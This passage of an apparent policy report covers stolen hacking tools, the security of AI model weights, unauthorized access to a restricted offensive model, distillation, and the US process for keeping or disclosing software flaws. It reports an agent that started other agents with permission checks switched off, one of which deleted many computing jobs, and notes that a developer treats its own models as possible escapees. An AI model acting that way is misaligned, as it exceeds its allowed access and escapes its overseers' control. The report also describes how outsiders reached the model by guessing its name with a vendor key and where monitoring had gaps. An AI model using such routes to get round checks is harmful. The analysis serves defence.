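FireEye may also have been lucky in who stole its tools. Schneier's *FireEye Hacked* reproduces a company statement in which FireEye said it wasn't sure whether the intruder meant to use the tools or publish them. Spies who were quietly reading government email had little reason to do either. EternalBlue had a patch as well, but the Shadow Brokers released it to everyone, including states that wanted to do damage, and it could spread without human help. If somebody had posted FireEye's tools online, organisations that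 were slow to patch might have suffered much more harm.

### Trenchant

Trenchant, part of the defence contractor L3Harris, makes zero-day exploits for the United States and its closest allies. Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's electronic spying agency, became Trenchant's general manager. Starting in April 2022, he stole at least eight components of the company's exploits and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. Operation Zero marketed its goods to foreign intelligence agencies and to customers outside NATO, according to The Record.

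Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet. Williams copied files from it onto a portable hard drive, moved them to a personal computer, removed anything that pointed to him or the company, and sent them to the broker under the name "John Taylor". Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that the first contract was for about $240,000 and a later one promised $2 million. The broker paid extra if an exploit kept working, and in one case Williams agreed to provide support for $10,000 a month.

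In October 2024, the month Williams became general manager, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its tools. The company opened an inquiry and put Williams in charge of the person running it. The inquiry found that a former employee had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet, but it found no break-in. Trenchant fired one of Williams's subordinates. According to Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*, prosecutors say Williams stood by while the man took the blame. In June 2025, Williams sold another tool, days before he met FBI agents to discuss the thefts. He confessed later that summer when they confronted him with the evidence.

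Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* announced his sentence in February 2026. The judge ordered him to repay the $1.3 million he had received under contracts worth up to $4 million. A later order added $10 million for his former employers, though prosecutors had sought $35 million. On the day of the sentencing, the U.S. government also imposed sanctions on Operation Zero and its owner, the first use of a law against the theft of American trade secrets (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

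Nobody has publicly identified a victim of these exploits. Prosecutors said the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices. Williams's lawyer replied that Williams had sold the ones he thought least likely to cause harm, but he had little control over what happened to them after the sale. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, the US Treasury said Operation Zero had resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user". Williams once recognised that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold. Zetter (2025) reported in *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer Even After Learning* that he then sold the Russians at least one more tool.

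Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces the spread of a set of iPhone exploits, also called Coruna, through 2025. A customer of a surveillance company had it in February, suspected Russian spies were using it against Ukrainians by the summer, and criminals in China were using it to steal cryptocurrency by the end of the year. It contained 23 exploits, most or all of them for flaws that Apple had fixed by then, according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*, so it mainly threatened people with old software. Google couldn't tell how the kit had changed hands. Some people suspect a connection to Trenchant because of the exploits' code names, but Google's report doesn't name the maker.

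### Insiders and late discoveries

The delay between each theft and its discovery varied a good deal:

| Holder | When the thief took the tools | When the holder found out | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team | By early July 2015 | July 2015 | The thief published them |
| NSA | Around 2013 for some, if Reuters was right | Soon afterwards for some; the rest is unclear | An employee or contractor owned up |
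| CIA | April 2016 | March 2017 | WikiLeaks published them |
| FireEye | 2020 | By early December 2020 | Its own staff noticed |
| Trenchant | From April 2022 | October 2024 | The FBI told it |

Of these holders, only FireEye is known to have detected the theft through its own monitoring. Stealing an exploit only requires copying it, so nothing goes missing. The CIA's task force thought that if Schulte had given the files to a hostile state instead of WikiLeaks, the agency "might still be unaware of the loss". This suggests that these cases aren't typical, because people tend to hear about thefts that end in publication or prosecution, which a competent spy avoids.

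Insiders carried out two of the five thefts and may have been involved in a third. Neither of the two known insiders, Schulte and Williams, had to break through much external security. Williams earned more than $2.25 million at Trenchant during the years he was stealing from it, so good pay doesn't reliably prevent theft. Vetting may not either, since he had presumably been vetted thoroughly during his years at an intelligence agency.

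More ordinary measures might have stopped both men. The CIA could have closed every open session when it withdrew Schulte's privileges, and stored its logs where an administrator couldn't delete them. Trenchant could have required a second person to approve any copy to a portable drive, and given the inquiry to someone with no access to the stolen code. That last measure costs almost nothing, and an AI developer could adopt it now by deciding who would investigate if the suspects included the head of security.

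Such measures would have helped less against the outsiders who broke into Hacking Team and FireEye. Contractors and suppliers fall between insiders and outsiders, because they aren't employees but their people or software are already inside the organization.

Preparation made a large difference after a theft or leak. FireEye had countermeasures ready when it announced the theft of its tools. The NSA's warning gave Microsoft time to fix the flaw that EternalBlue exploited a month before the exploit became public, and the damage would surely have been worse without that warning. The CIA's centre had built its weapons without preparing "mitigation packages" in case they leaked. Adobe, which had no warning, had to write a patch while criminals were already using the exploit.

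### What a plan for a stolen model could contain

If the developer of a model like GPT-6 Cyber discovered that somebody had copied its weights nine weeks earlier, it couldn't list every flaw the model might exploit, as FireEye could for its tools. The stolen model could go on finding new flaws for as long as the thief had computers to run it on.

The developer should first find out whether the thief also took the flaws the model has already discovered and the exploits it has built. These resemble the NSA's collection, and the usual remedies work on them. The developer can report every unfixed flaw to the people who maintain the software, warn them that an attacker may already have the exploit, and publish ways of detecting it. This will go much faster if the developer has kept an up-to-date list of unfixed flaws and the right person to call about each one. The developer should also store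 the list apart from the weights, so that one theft doesn't yield both.

The developer's best resource for finding undiscovered flaws is its own copy of the model. It can search the most important software and try to find the flaws before the thief does. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost about $1.2 million, so 50 searches of that size would cost about $60 million, which a leading developer could afford. The developer has more computing power than most thieves and can get help from the software's makers. But the thief has a nine-week head start and needs only one good flaw, while the defenders have to find and fix as many as they can. The two searches may also find different flaws, even though they use the same model.

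The searches would also produce far more reports than volunteer maintainers could handle. A useful plan would therefore set aside money and engineers to write patches, and rank the programs in advance, starting with those that an attacker can reach over the internet and that hospitals, banks and power companies all use. Better still, the developer would run these searches before any theft, as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do, so that the flaws the model finds most easily are already fixed if it is stolen.

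WannaCry showed that releasing a patch isn't enough. Hospitals also need to know which updates to install immediately and what to do when an old scanner can't be updated. Often they can turn off the vulnerable feature or disconnect the machine from the rest of the network. Before WannaCry, for example, administrators could have turned off the outdated version of Windows file sharing that EternalBlue exploited. Government agencies could prepare such instructions for the most common systems and practice sending them out.

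Defenders would have to detect attacks mostly by spotting what intruders do once inside a network. The developer could help by publishing records of the model attacking test networks, which would show the order in which it tends to try techniques. A stolen copy might follow the same pattern for a while, although a thief could change it by retraining the model.

A harder decision is whether to give the model to many more defenders. If the thief has posted the weights online, restricting the developer's own version protects very little, and hospitals and small firms should probably get it at once. If one foreign intelligence service has the weights and is keeping them secret, opening access to everyone would give criminals a capability they don't yet have. It would make more sense to quickly enlarge the group of vetted defenders and run the model on behalf of everyone else. The developer may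 not know for months which situation it is in, so it should agree with governments beforehand on what to do when the thief is unknown.

An organization whose tool is stolen will be tempted to keep quiet until it knows more. A few days' silence may be reasonable while investigators watch an intruder who is still in the network, or while the makers of the most exposed software prepare. After that, secrecy mainly keeps the information from defenders, because the thief already has it.

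## How strongly must the weights and the accounts be protected?

A developer can lose control of an offensive model in three ways. A thief can copy the weights and use them indefinitely without the developer's monitoring. A thief can also take over an approved account and use the model until the developer closes the account. In *distillation*, a rival collects the model's answers and trains another model on them. This copies part of the model's skill, and collecting the answers can look like ordinary use.

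### Five levels of security

The usual scale for weight security comes from the report *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for the report. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

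| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Standard security products; sign-in with more than a password; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; physical sign-in keys; a watch on every copy; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them; approval by more than one person; two independent layers of defence |
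| SL4 | Routine operations by leading spy agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; protection of the weights even while the processor is using them; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; eight layers |

To decide what each level needs, the researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, most of which attackers had already used against other targets. They range from exploiting unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. Experts then rated how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. Eight seemed feasible only for the two strongest classes. Others cost less than many security specialists realise. For example, a $180 USB cable can give someone full remote control of a computer.

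Strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. A well-guarded server is little help if a researcher has a copy of the weights on a laptop. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, AI companies still sometimes keep weights on researchers' own machines, which would fall short even of SL2.

Because the weights are so large, limiting how fast data can leave the hardware would slow a thief down. At one megabyte a second, copying a two-terabyte file would take 23 days, which would give the security team a chance to notice. But a popular model has to send answers to many people, and RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits could work without hurting legitimate use. They also disagreed about how many staff should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could never be secure unless the developer cut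 that number to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their opinions on the top two levels ranged from thinking that SL3 would already stop everybody to thinking that nothing could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible. A claim to meet SL2 is therefore more informative about a developer's real security than a claim to meet SL4.

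The scale also predates models that can build zero-day exploits for about $1,280 each. In 2024, a large stock of zero-days was one of the main differences between spy agencies and criminal gangs, and a reason for the four layers at SL4. A gang with a stolen account on an offensive model might now have one too. If so, SL3 will stop fewer criminals than RAND expected.

### Where the developers stand

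Anthropic uses its own standard, ASL-3, which resembles SL3 but covers fewer insiders. It is meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, not just highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. That is a large exclusion, given that Trenchant's own general manager stole its exploits.

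States that attack with new chains of zero-days are also out of scope. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's analysis of the company's report, relays Anthropic's view that no leading developer, including Anthropic, can yet protect its weights against such attackers. If Anthropic is right, no company offering an offensive model has reached SL4.

Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including two-person approval for access, limits on outgoing data and hourly sign-ins for the most powerful cloud accounts. It redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so an outsider can't judge how complete the protection is. Anthropic also expects the weights to become harder to protect, partly because identity checks and measures against distillation close off easier routes, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

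Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in early April, after the security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also had to consider its own models a possible threat, since they might break out of its systems or help someone else break in.

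Anthropic's monitoring had wide gaps in August. Automated monitors read only 0.2% of one large category of internal traffic. In one incident, an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared. If that agent had copied a file instead, they might never have known. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented this, but in August its monitoring still didn't cover all use of sensitive clusters.

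OpenAI has been less specific about which attackers it can stop. In a 2023 statement quoted by VentureBeat, it said it shared the weights of its proprietary models only with Microsoft, its technology partner. OpenAI added protection for Astra's weights in August 2026, but its description of the change doesn't allow a comparison with RAND's levels.

Outsiders have tested parts of this security, but not all of any developer's protection for its weights. Early in 2026, a staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had patched some of them by August.

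In October, the security start-up Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026) gives a fuller account, summarising a Washington Post investigation. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. According to Anthropic, Cathedral spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, then got in through commercial office software that other companies also use. It reached salary details, meeting notes and staff chats about advanced models, but no weights.

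Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications and broken the programme's rules. Cathedral sells security tools, so it benefits from a frightening result. But Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post and thought the problem was serious. He also thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

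RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to the 2024 work, examines how to protect the ideas behind a model, which a thief could use to build a similar one, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. Limits on outgoing data help protect weights because the file is very large. They would do little to protect an important idea, which an employee can give away in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible.

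### How outsiders got into Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that only selected partners would get Mythos Preview. A handful of other people started using it the same day. They belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord whose members look for information about unreleased models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made this public two weeks later.

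One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic and had some access through that job. The others needed to know where Anthropic had put the new model. According to Fortune (2026), they guessed its location using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they guessed the model's web address. In eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, Shane Fry of RunSafe Security described the reported method as simply changing a model name.

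The group's source gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the members had used the model regularly but not for hacking. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* mentions harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

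Anthropic's August risk report appears to describe the same incident but explains it somewhat differently. After an outside tip in April, the company found that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, whose workers rate and correct a model's answers, had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform. This gave them an *API key*, a code that lets a program use a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route was open for several weeks and could be used to access Mythos Preview for roughly two of them. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It found that nobody had reached the weights or customers' data.

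Ninety minutes is a good response time, but the intruders had already had the model for two weeks, and Anthropic learned about them from someone else. They also gave a reporter a demonstration, which a criminal with the same access would have had no reason to do. In September, Anthropic (2026) said it had found no malicious activity on Mythos or Fable between December 2025 and August 2026. This is reassuring about what the group did, but less reassuring about how quickly Anthropic would notice a more discreet group.

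Anthropic had chosen its partners carefully but paid much less attention to its vendors. Over the eleven months to April 2026, about 50,000 people used the platforms through which vendors supply human feedback on Anthropic's models. Only the vendors had vetted these people. A setting on the platforms turned off both the filters that block dangerous biology requests and the logging of what those filters would have caught. Most of these people presumably had no way to reach Mythos, but Anthropic had not considered the platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report.

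Fairly ordinary controls would have helped. The most useful would have been to limit each vendor's key to the models its staff needed for their assigned tasks, so that anyone who correctly guessed Mythos Preview's name would have received an error message. Anthropic could also have changed its naming habits after the Mercor theft, although hard-to-guess names only delay a determined intruder.

An alarm would also have been simple, because only about fifty outside organisations were supposed to be using Mythos Preview in April, and a request from a data-labelling account was therefore suspicious whatever it contained. Keys that expire quickly and work only from approved networks would have helped if somebody had copied one. RAND had already listed vendors among the routes to a developer's weights in 2024, and recommended security reviews of suppliers at SL2.

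Similar precautions protect the approved organisations. Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts or keys against the customers they belonged to, and it caught several only by looking across many requests over time. This is one reason it wants to keep 30 days of records for its most capable models. Those records might reveal an intruder in a hospital's own account, a benefit to weigh against any objection the hospital has about patient confidentiality.

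### Copying a model through its answers

Developers legitimately distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. In February 2026, according to Lawfare, Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission through 16 million exchanges on 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a legitimate customer could easily reach, so the developer has to recognise that the accounts are linked.

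On 8 September the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on the practice. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies accuse these companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. CyberScoop reports that the companies used systems to spread millions of requests across different accounts and platforms.

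The advisory is good evidence of large-scale distillation, but weaker evidence that distillation has transferred offensive skill. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists the abilities at stake as reasoning, coding and agentic work. These help with hacking, since a model that builds exploits spends much of its time reading code, running programs and trying again. But a model could become a much better programmer through distillation without learning how to get past a browser's defences. We also can't tell from a token count how much of a Chinese model's ability came from copying and how much from its developer's own research.

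Anthropic tested this more directly by training basic models on transcripts from its own products, with and without its defences against distillation, and measuring how much the models improved. One defence summarises Claude's reasoning before the user sees it. The other has a smaller model paraphrase the comments that Claude writes between actions, because an imitator could learn from the originals how to work through a long task. The defences clearly reduced the improvement on tests of coding and cyber skill, so the models must have learned something about hacking from the unprotected transcripts. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get round them.

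The company counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects at least about 10,000 transcripts and produces a real improvement on high-risk skills. If each transcript contained a hundred exchanges, the 16 million exchanges reported in February would make 160,000 transcripts, 16 times that number. Most of them probably did not involve exploits, and the public models refuse many exploit requests.

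For that reason, a distiller who wanted offensive skill would do best to get into an approved account. Anthropic's Red Team Access allows up to 75 users per organisation, who could together produce 10,000 transcripts at about 133 each. A busy testing firm might produce that many in a few months of legitimate work, so a simple cap on use would not distinguish it from a front company. The developer would have to look for other signs, such as requests that cover every kind of flaw evenly and never return to the same client's software.

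A distilled model may also fall behind. In Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that such models might not keep their abilities as developers get better at stopping distillation. Anyone distilling a model needs new answers from each later model to keep up. Someone who steals the weights gets all of a model's abilities at once, but only for that version.

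### Fifty holders or two hundred

Each organisation with access is another place where a thief might get in. If each has an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of its access, the chance that all *n* organisations keep control for the year is 0.99ⁿ, and the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 39% for 50 organisations, roughly the size of Project Glasswing in April, and about 87% for 200, its approximate size after the June expansion.

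Nobody has measured the real rate, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Yearly chance for each organisation | At least one loss among 50 | At least one loss among 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that a break-in at one organisation does not change the chance of a break-in at another. In reality, many of these organisations use the same office software, of the kind through which Cathedral got into Anthropic. Shared weaknesses make it less likely that a year will include any loss, but more likely that several organisations will lose access together. In the extreme case, where all 200 depend on one product and nothing else can go wrong, the chance of any loss in a year is 1%, and that loss would affect all 200 at once.

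*n* should include the developer's own contractors and suppliers as well as the approved organisations, because the outsiders who used Mythos Preview got in through a vendor.

An 87% chance of a loss sounds like a strong argument against admitting 200 organisations. With hosted access, though, the length of each loss matters as much as the number. At 1% each, 200 organisations would suffer two losses a year on average. If the developer took 14 days to notice each one, as with Mythos Preview, thieves would have 28 days of use. If it took one day, they would have two. Fifty organisations with the slower detection would give thieves seven days, so a developer that quadrupled its membership and learned to notice intruders within a day would still be better off. (A thief can still do a lot in a day.)

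Handing out 50 copies of the weights, each with the same 1% yearly chance of theft, would create a 39% chance of an irreversible loss in the first year and a 78% chance within three years. Faster detection would barely help, because the thief would still have the model. The risk per copy might well be higher than 1%, since every bank and power company with a copy would need the kind of protection that Anthropic, with far more money and expertise, is still trying to build.

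Some defenders will still want a model that doesn't depend on a developer's ordinary servers, perhaps because they handle state secrets. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes running the model in a facility with very limited outside connections, fixed software and strict control over who enters. RAND believes proven technology is good enough to build one now. A government could use a few such sites for its most sensitive work without sending the weights to each agency.

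RAND leaves others to decide which level a particular model needs. For a model that can find and exploit zero-days cheaply, SL3 seems the least a developer should accept, and the protection should cover the sophisticated insiders that ASL-3 leaves out. Otherwise a criminal gang could get the model by bribing one well-placed employee. SL4 is the better target because spy agencies have an obvious use for the model, and they sometimes lose what they hold, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. SL4 would make the developer's work much slower and less convenient, which is probably why no developer has reached it.

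Extra protection for the restricted product alone would not be enough. Mythos and Fable have the same weights, so a thief who stole them from any server running Fable, the public model, could run them without the classifiers that make Fable safer. OpenAI could isolate GPT-6 Cyber much more than Astra because it has few customers, but if Irregular is right that Astra has most of the same skill, a thief would steal Astra instead.

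## Can the process for keeping or disclosing flaws guide decisions about models?

When a government finds a flaw in widely used software, it can tell the maker, so everyone gets a fix, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. The United States has a written procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (an *equity* is an agency's stake in the outcome). A developer deciding how widely to release an offensive model faces some of the same questions, and parts of the procedure would help. But the procedure assumes that a patch can end the danger and that the government controls the secret, and neither is true of a commercial model.

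### How the American process works

The White House published the current charter on 15 November 2017. Dark Reading (2017) reported that technology experts had been demanding more openness, especially after the Shadow Brokers leak. The charter's policy is to disclose flaws "absent a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using them for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. It counts as publicly known once the maker has heard of it. Suppose an NSA analyst finds that the clinic's booking program never checks the length of a name, and the maker doesn't know about the flaw. The agency must submit it to the office that administers the process, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it. Inside Privacy notes that the NSA also runs that office.

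The office tells the other agencies within one business day. Any agency with a stake has five business days to say whether it agrees with the recommendation. If one disagrees, the agencies' experts meet within seven business days to look for a compromise. If they can't find one, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly and votes if it can't reach consensus. An agency that loses has five business days to contest the result, and the dispute then goes up through the National Security Council. If the decision is to disclose the flaw, the product's maker should normally hear within seven business days. If the decision is to keep it, the board reviews it every year.

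Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: Defense (which includes the NSA), the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, Justice (which includes the FBI), Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy, Commerce and the White House budget office. Several of them have little use for a secret flaw but much to lose from an attack on banks or power stations.

The charter gives them four groups of considerations:

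- *Defence.* How widely do people use the product? What access does an attacker need, and how much harm could follow? How likely are others to find the flaw or learn of it? Will the maker produce a patch, and will people install it?
- *Intelligence, policing and military operations.* How useful is the flaw against important targets, and could the agency get the same result another way?
- *Commerce.* How would relations with industry suffer if companies learned that the government had known?
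- *International relations.* How would foreign governments react to the same news?

The board can also choose an option between keeping a flaw secret and fully disclosing it. It can tell selected organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, limit how agencies use it, inform allies secretly, or inform the maker indirectly.

Some flaws never reach the board. Agencies don't have to submit flaws found in open, unclassified research, or weaknesses caused by a customer setting up a product badly. The most controversial exception covers agreements with outside partners, including non-disclosure agreements. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to get into the iPhone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It then said it couldn't submit the flaw because it had not bought the technical details. An agency can therefore use a flaw without knowing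 enough about it to disclose it.

The government has published few numbers. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, in products made or used in the United States. That percentage doesn't show how dangerous the rest were, and makers had already fixed some of them. Congress has required annual figures since 2019. The first published count, which Zetter reported in 2025, was 39 disclosures in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws the government had considered in earlier years, so repeat reviews sometimes change the outcome. The government did not publish how many flaws it kept. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, estimated in 2016 that its total stock was probably in the dozens.

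### Britain and China

GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency, published its own process in 2018, which also starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw first, and harder cases go to a board whose chair usually comes from the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that defends British networks. The centre's chief executive oversees the process, and flaws that are kept secret are reviewed at least every 12 months. Britain therefore puts a defender in charge, whereas in the United States the NSA runs the office, but the British defender still belongs to the same organisation as the spies.

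GCHQ's process for keeping or disclosing flaws exempts those in products the maker no longer supports, on the grounds that nobody would fix them. The WannaCry attack makes that exemption look doubtful, since Microsoft patched some unsupported versions of Windows after the attack began.

China's rule, in force since September 2021, instead requires a company that sells network products in China to report a flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. With few exceptions, researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. They also may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how the companies' reports reach bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency.

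The American and British processes cover flaws that the government holds, whereas under China's rule the government learns of flaws that others hold, usually before a patch exists. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging tool used by a huge number of programs, and reported it to the volunteers who maintain the tool. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

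If a defender uses an American model to find a flaw in a product sold in China and reports it to the maker, the maker may have to tell the Chinese state within two days. This is a good reason to send a patch with the report, but not to withhold the report, because the flaw would then stay open.

### The criticisms, and EternalBlue

On the day the charter came out, New America's *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017) welcomed the new information about a process it called "highly secretive". Part of the charter is still classified, and outsiders can't check a decision. The process also rests on presidential policy, which a later president could change without Congress. A 2017 bill that would have written the process into law and made Homeland Security its chair didn't pass. Critics also object that the NSA, which administers the process, has more to lose from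 disclosure than almost anyone.

Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, responded to the broader criticism that a government shouldn't keep any flaws secret. In a post quoted by the National Cryptologic Foundation (2017), he argued that some flaws give access to "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". He called weighing those benefits against the risks "a vital responsibility of the Federal Government".

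EternalBlue shows how hard it is to weigh the value of keeping a flaw against the danger. Former officials told the Washington Post that the NSA had used it for more than five years, that it produced extraordinary intelligence, and that some of them had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep. The government has never said whether the flaw went through the process, which the White House revived in 2014 after years of little use.

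The case for disclosure was strong on the charter's defensive questions, since nearly every organisation ran Windows and an exploit could spread by itself. The case for keeping the flaw secret rested on the intelligence it provided and the hope that nobody else would find it. As far as anyone knows, nobody else did find it independently, but the agency lost control of it.

Under the charter, the board considers how likely others are to learn of a flaw, so a careful board would include the risk of theft. But the charter doesn't cover the security of the agency holding the flaw, and an agency is unlikely to volunteer that its own security is weak. A better question would require the agency to show when an independent party last tested its security.

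The government's defenders can fairly point out that a patch was available 59 days before WannaCry. Disclosure several years earlier would have given hospitals years instead of weeks to install a patch, though some with old computers would still have missed it. Microsoft could also have built later versions of Windows without the flaw.

### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

The strongest technical argument for keeping a flaw secret is that nobody else is likely to find it. Two studies in 2017 estimated how often others find the same flaw, with rather different results.

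In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND compared about 200 zero-day exploits, collected by a private group over 14 years, with flaws that became public. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, and outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock each year. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of AI and vulnerability research by Lbath, Suri and colleagues, still cites that rate.

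Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,000 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. From the flaws that two or more people had reported separately, they estimated that at least two people independently discover 15% to 20% of flaws within a year.

Most of the difference probably comes from which flaws each team could see. RAND's flaws came from skilled specialists who wanted exploits that would last, so they had reason to look where others weren't. The flaws in the study by Herr and colleagues came mainly from public reports on popular programs, where many people hunt with similar tools, sometimes for a reward. The measures also differed, since RAND asked how often a secret flaw became public, while Herr and colleagues asked how often two people reported the same one. Neither team could see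 the case that worries defenders most, in which a hostile government finds the flaw and also keeps quiet, so both rates could be too low.

Small differences in the yearly rate at which others find a kept flaw add up. If they find it with probability *r* each year, the chance that it stays unfound for *t* years is (1 − *r*)ᵗ, and the chance that somebody has found it by then is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ.

| Yearly rate | Found by others within one year | Within five years | Time until half are found |
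|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 5.7% | 25% | 11.8 years |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 15% | 56% | 4.3 years |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 20% | 67% | 3.1 years |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 50% | 97% | 1 year |

At RAND's rate, an agency that kept 100 flaws for five years would expect others to find about 25 of them. If the rate were 50% a year, others would find about 97, including 50 before the first annual review.

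The formula wrongly assumes that every flaw has the same chance of being found every year. In RAND's data, a quarter of the exploits lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. At a constant 5.7% a year, losing the first quarter would take nearly five years. Some flaws are evidently much easier to find than others, and RAND couldn't identify any feature that would distinguish them in advance.

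### What AI discovery does to a secret flaw

Both studies cover a period when people searched for flaws themselves, with help from much weaker tools. Nobody has published a comparable yearly rate for 2026, because calculating one requires a list of secret flaws, but several newer findings are relevant.

Old flaws are being found much faster. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new entries in the public CVE catalogue from January to October 2026, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Where they could date the code, severe flaws at least ten years old were turning up between July and October 2026 at six to eleven times the previous year's monthly rate. An agency might have been relying on flaws like these. AI is likely connected to the increase, but this is unproved. Fewer than 3% of the entries name an AI system as the finder, and outside the Linux kernel the age of the code is known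 for very few.

More direct evidence comes from testing whether models can rediscover known flaws. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva et al., 2026) used 95 flaws that AI tools from AISLE, the security company that employs the researchers, had found in eight open-source projects. Ten small, cheap models received the relevant files but no description of the flaw, and each made four passes. An AI judge accepted an answer only if it identified the right code, cause, method of attack and effect. The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws, and all ten together found 85.

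That is a striking result for models far below the frontier, but the models were given preselected files, which made the job easier. The flaws were also already public, so some models may have seen them in training. With the optional briefing on the code, the median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31% in C, which is used to write much of the software that spies most want to break into, including operating systems.

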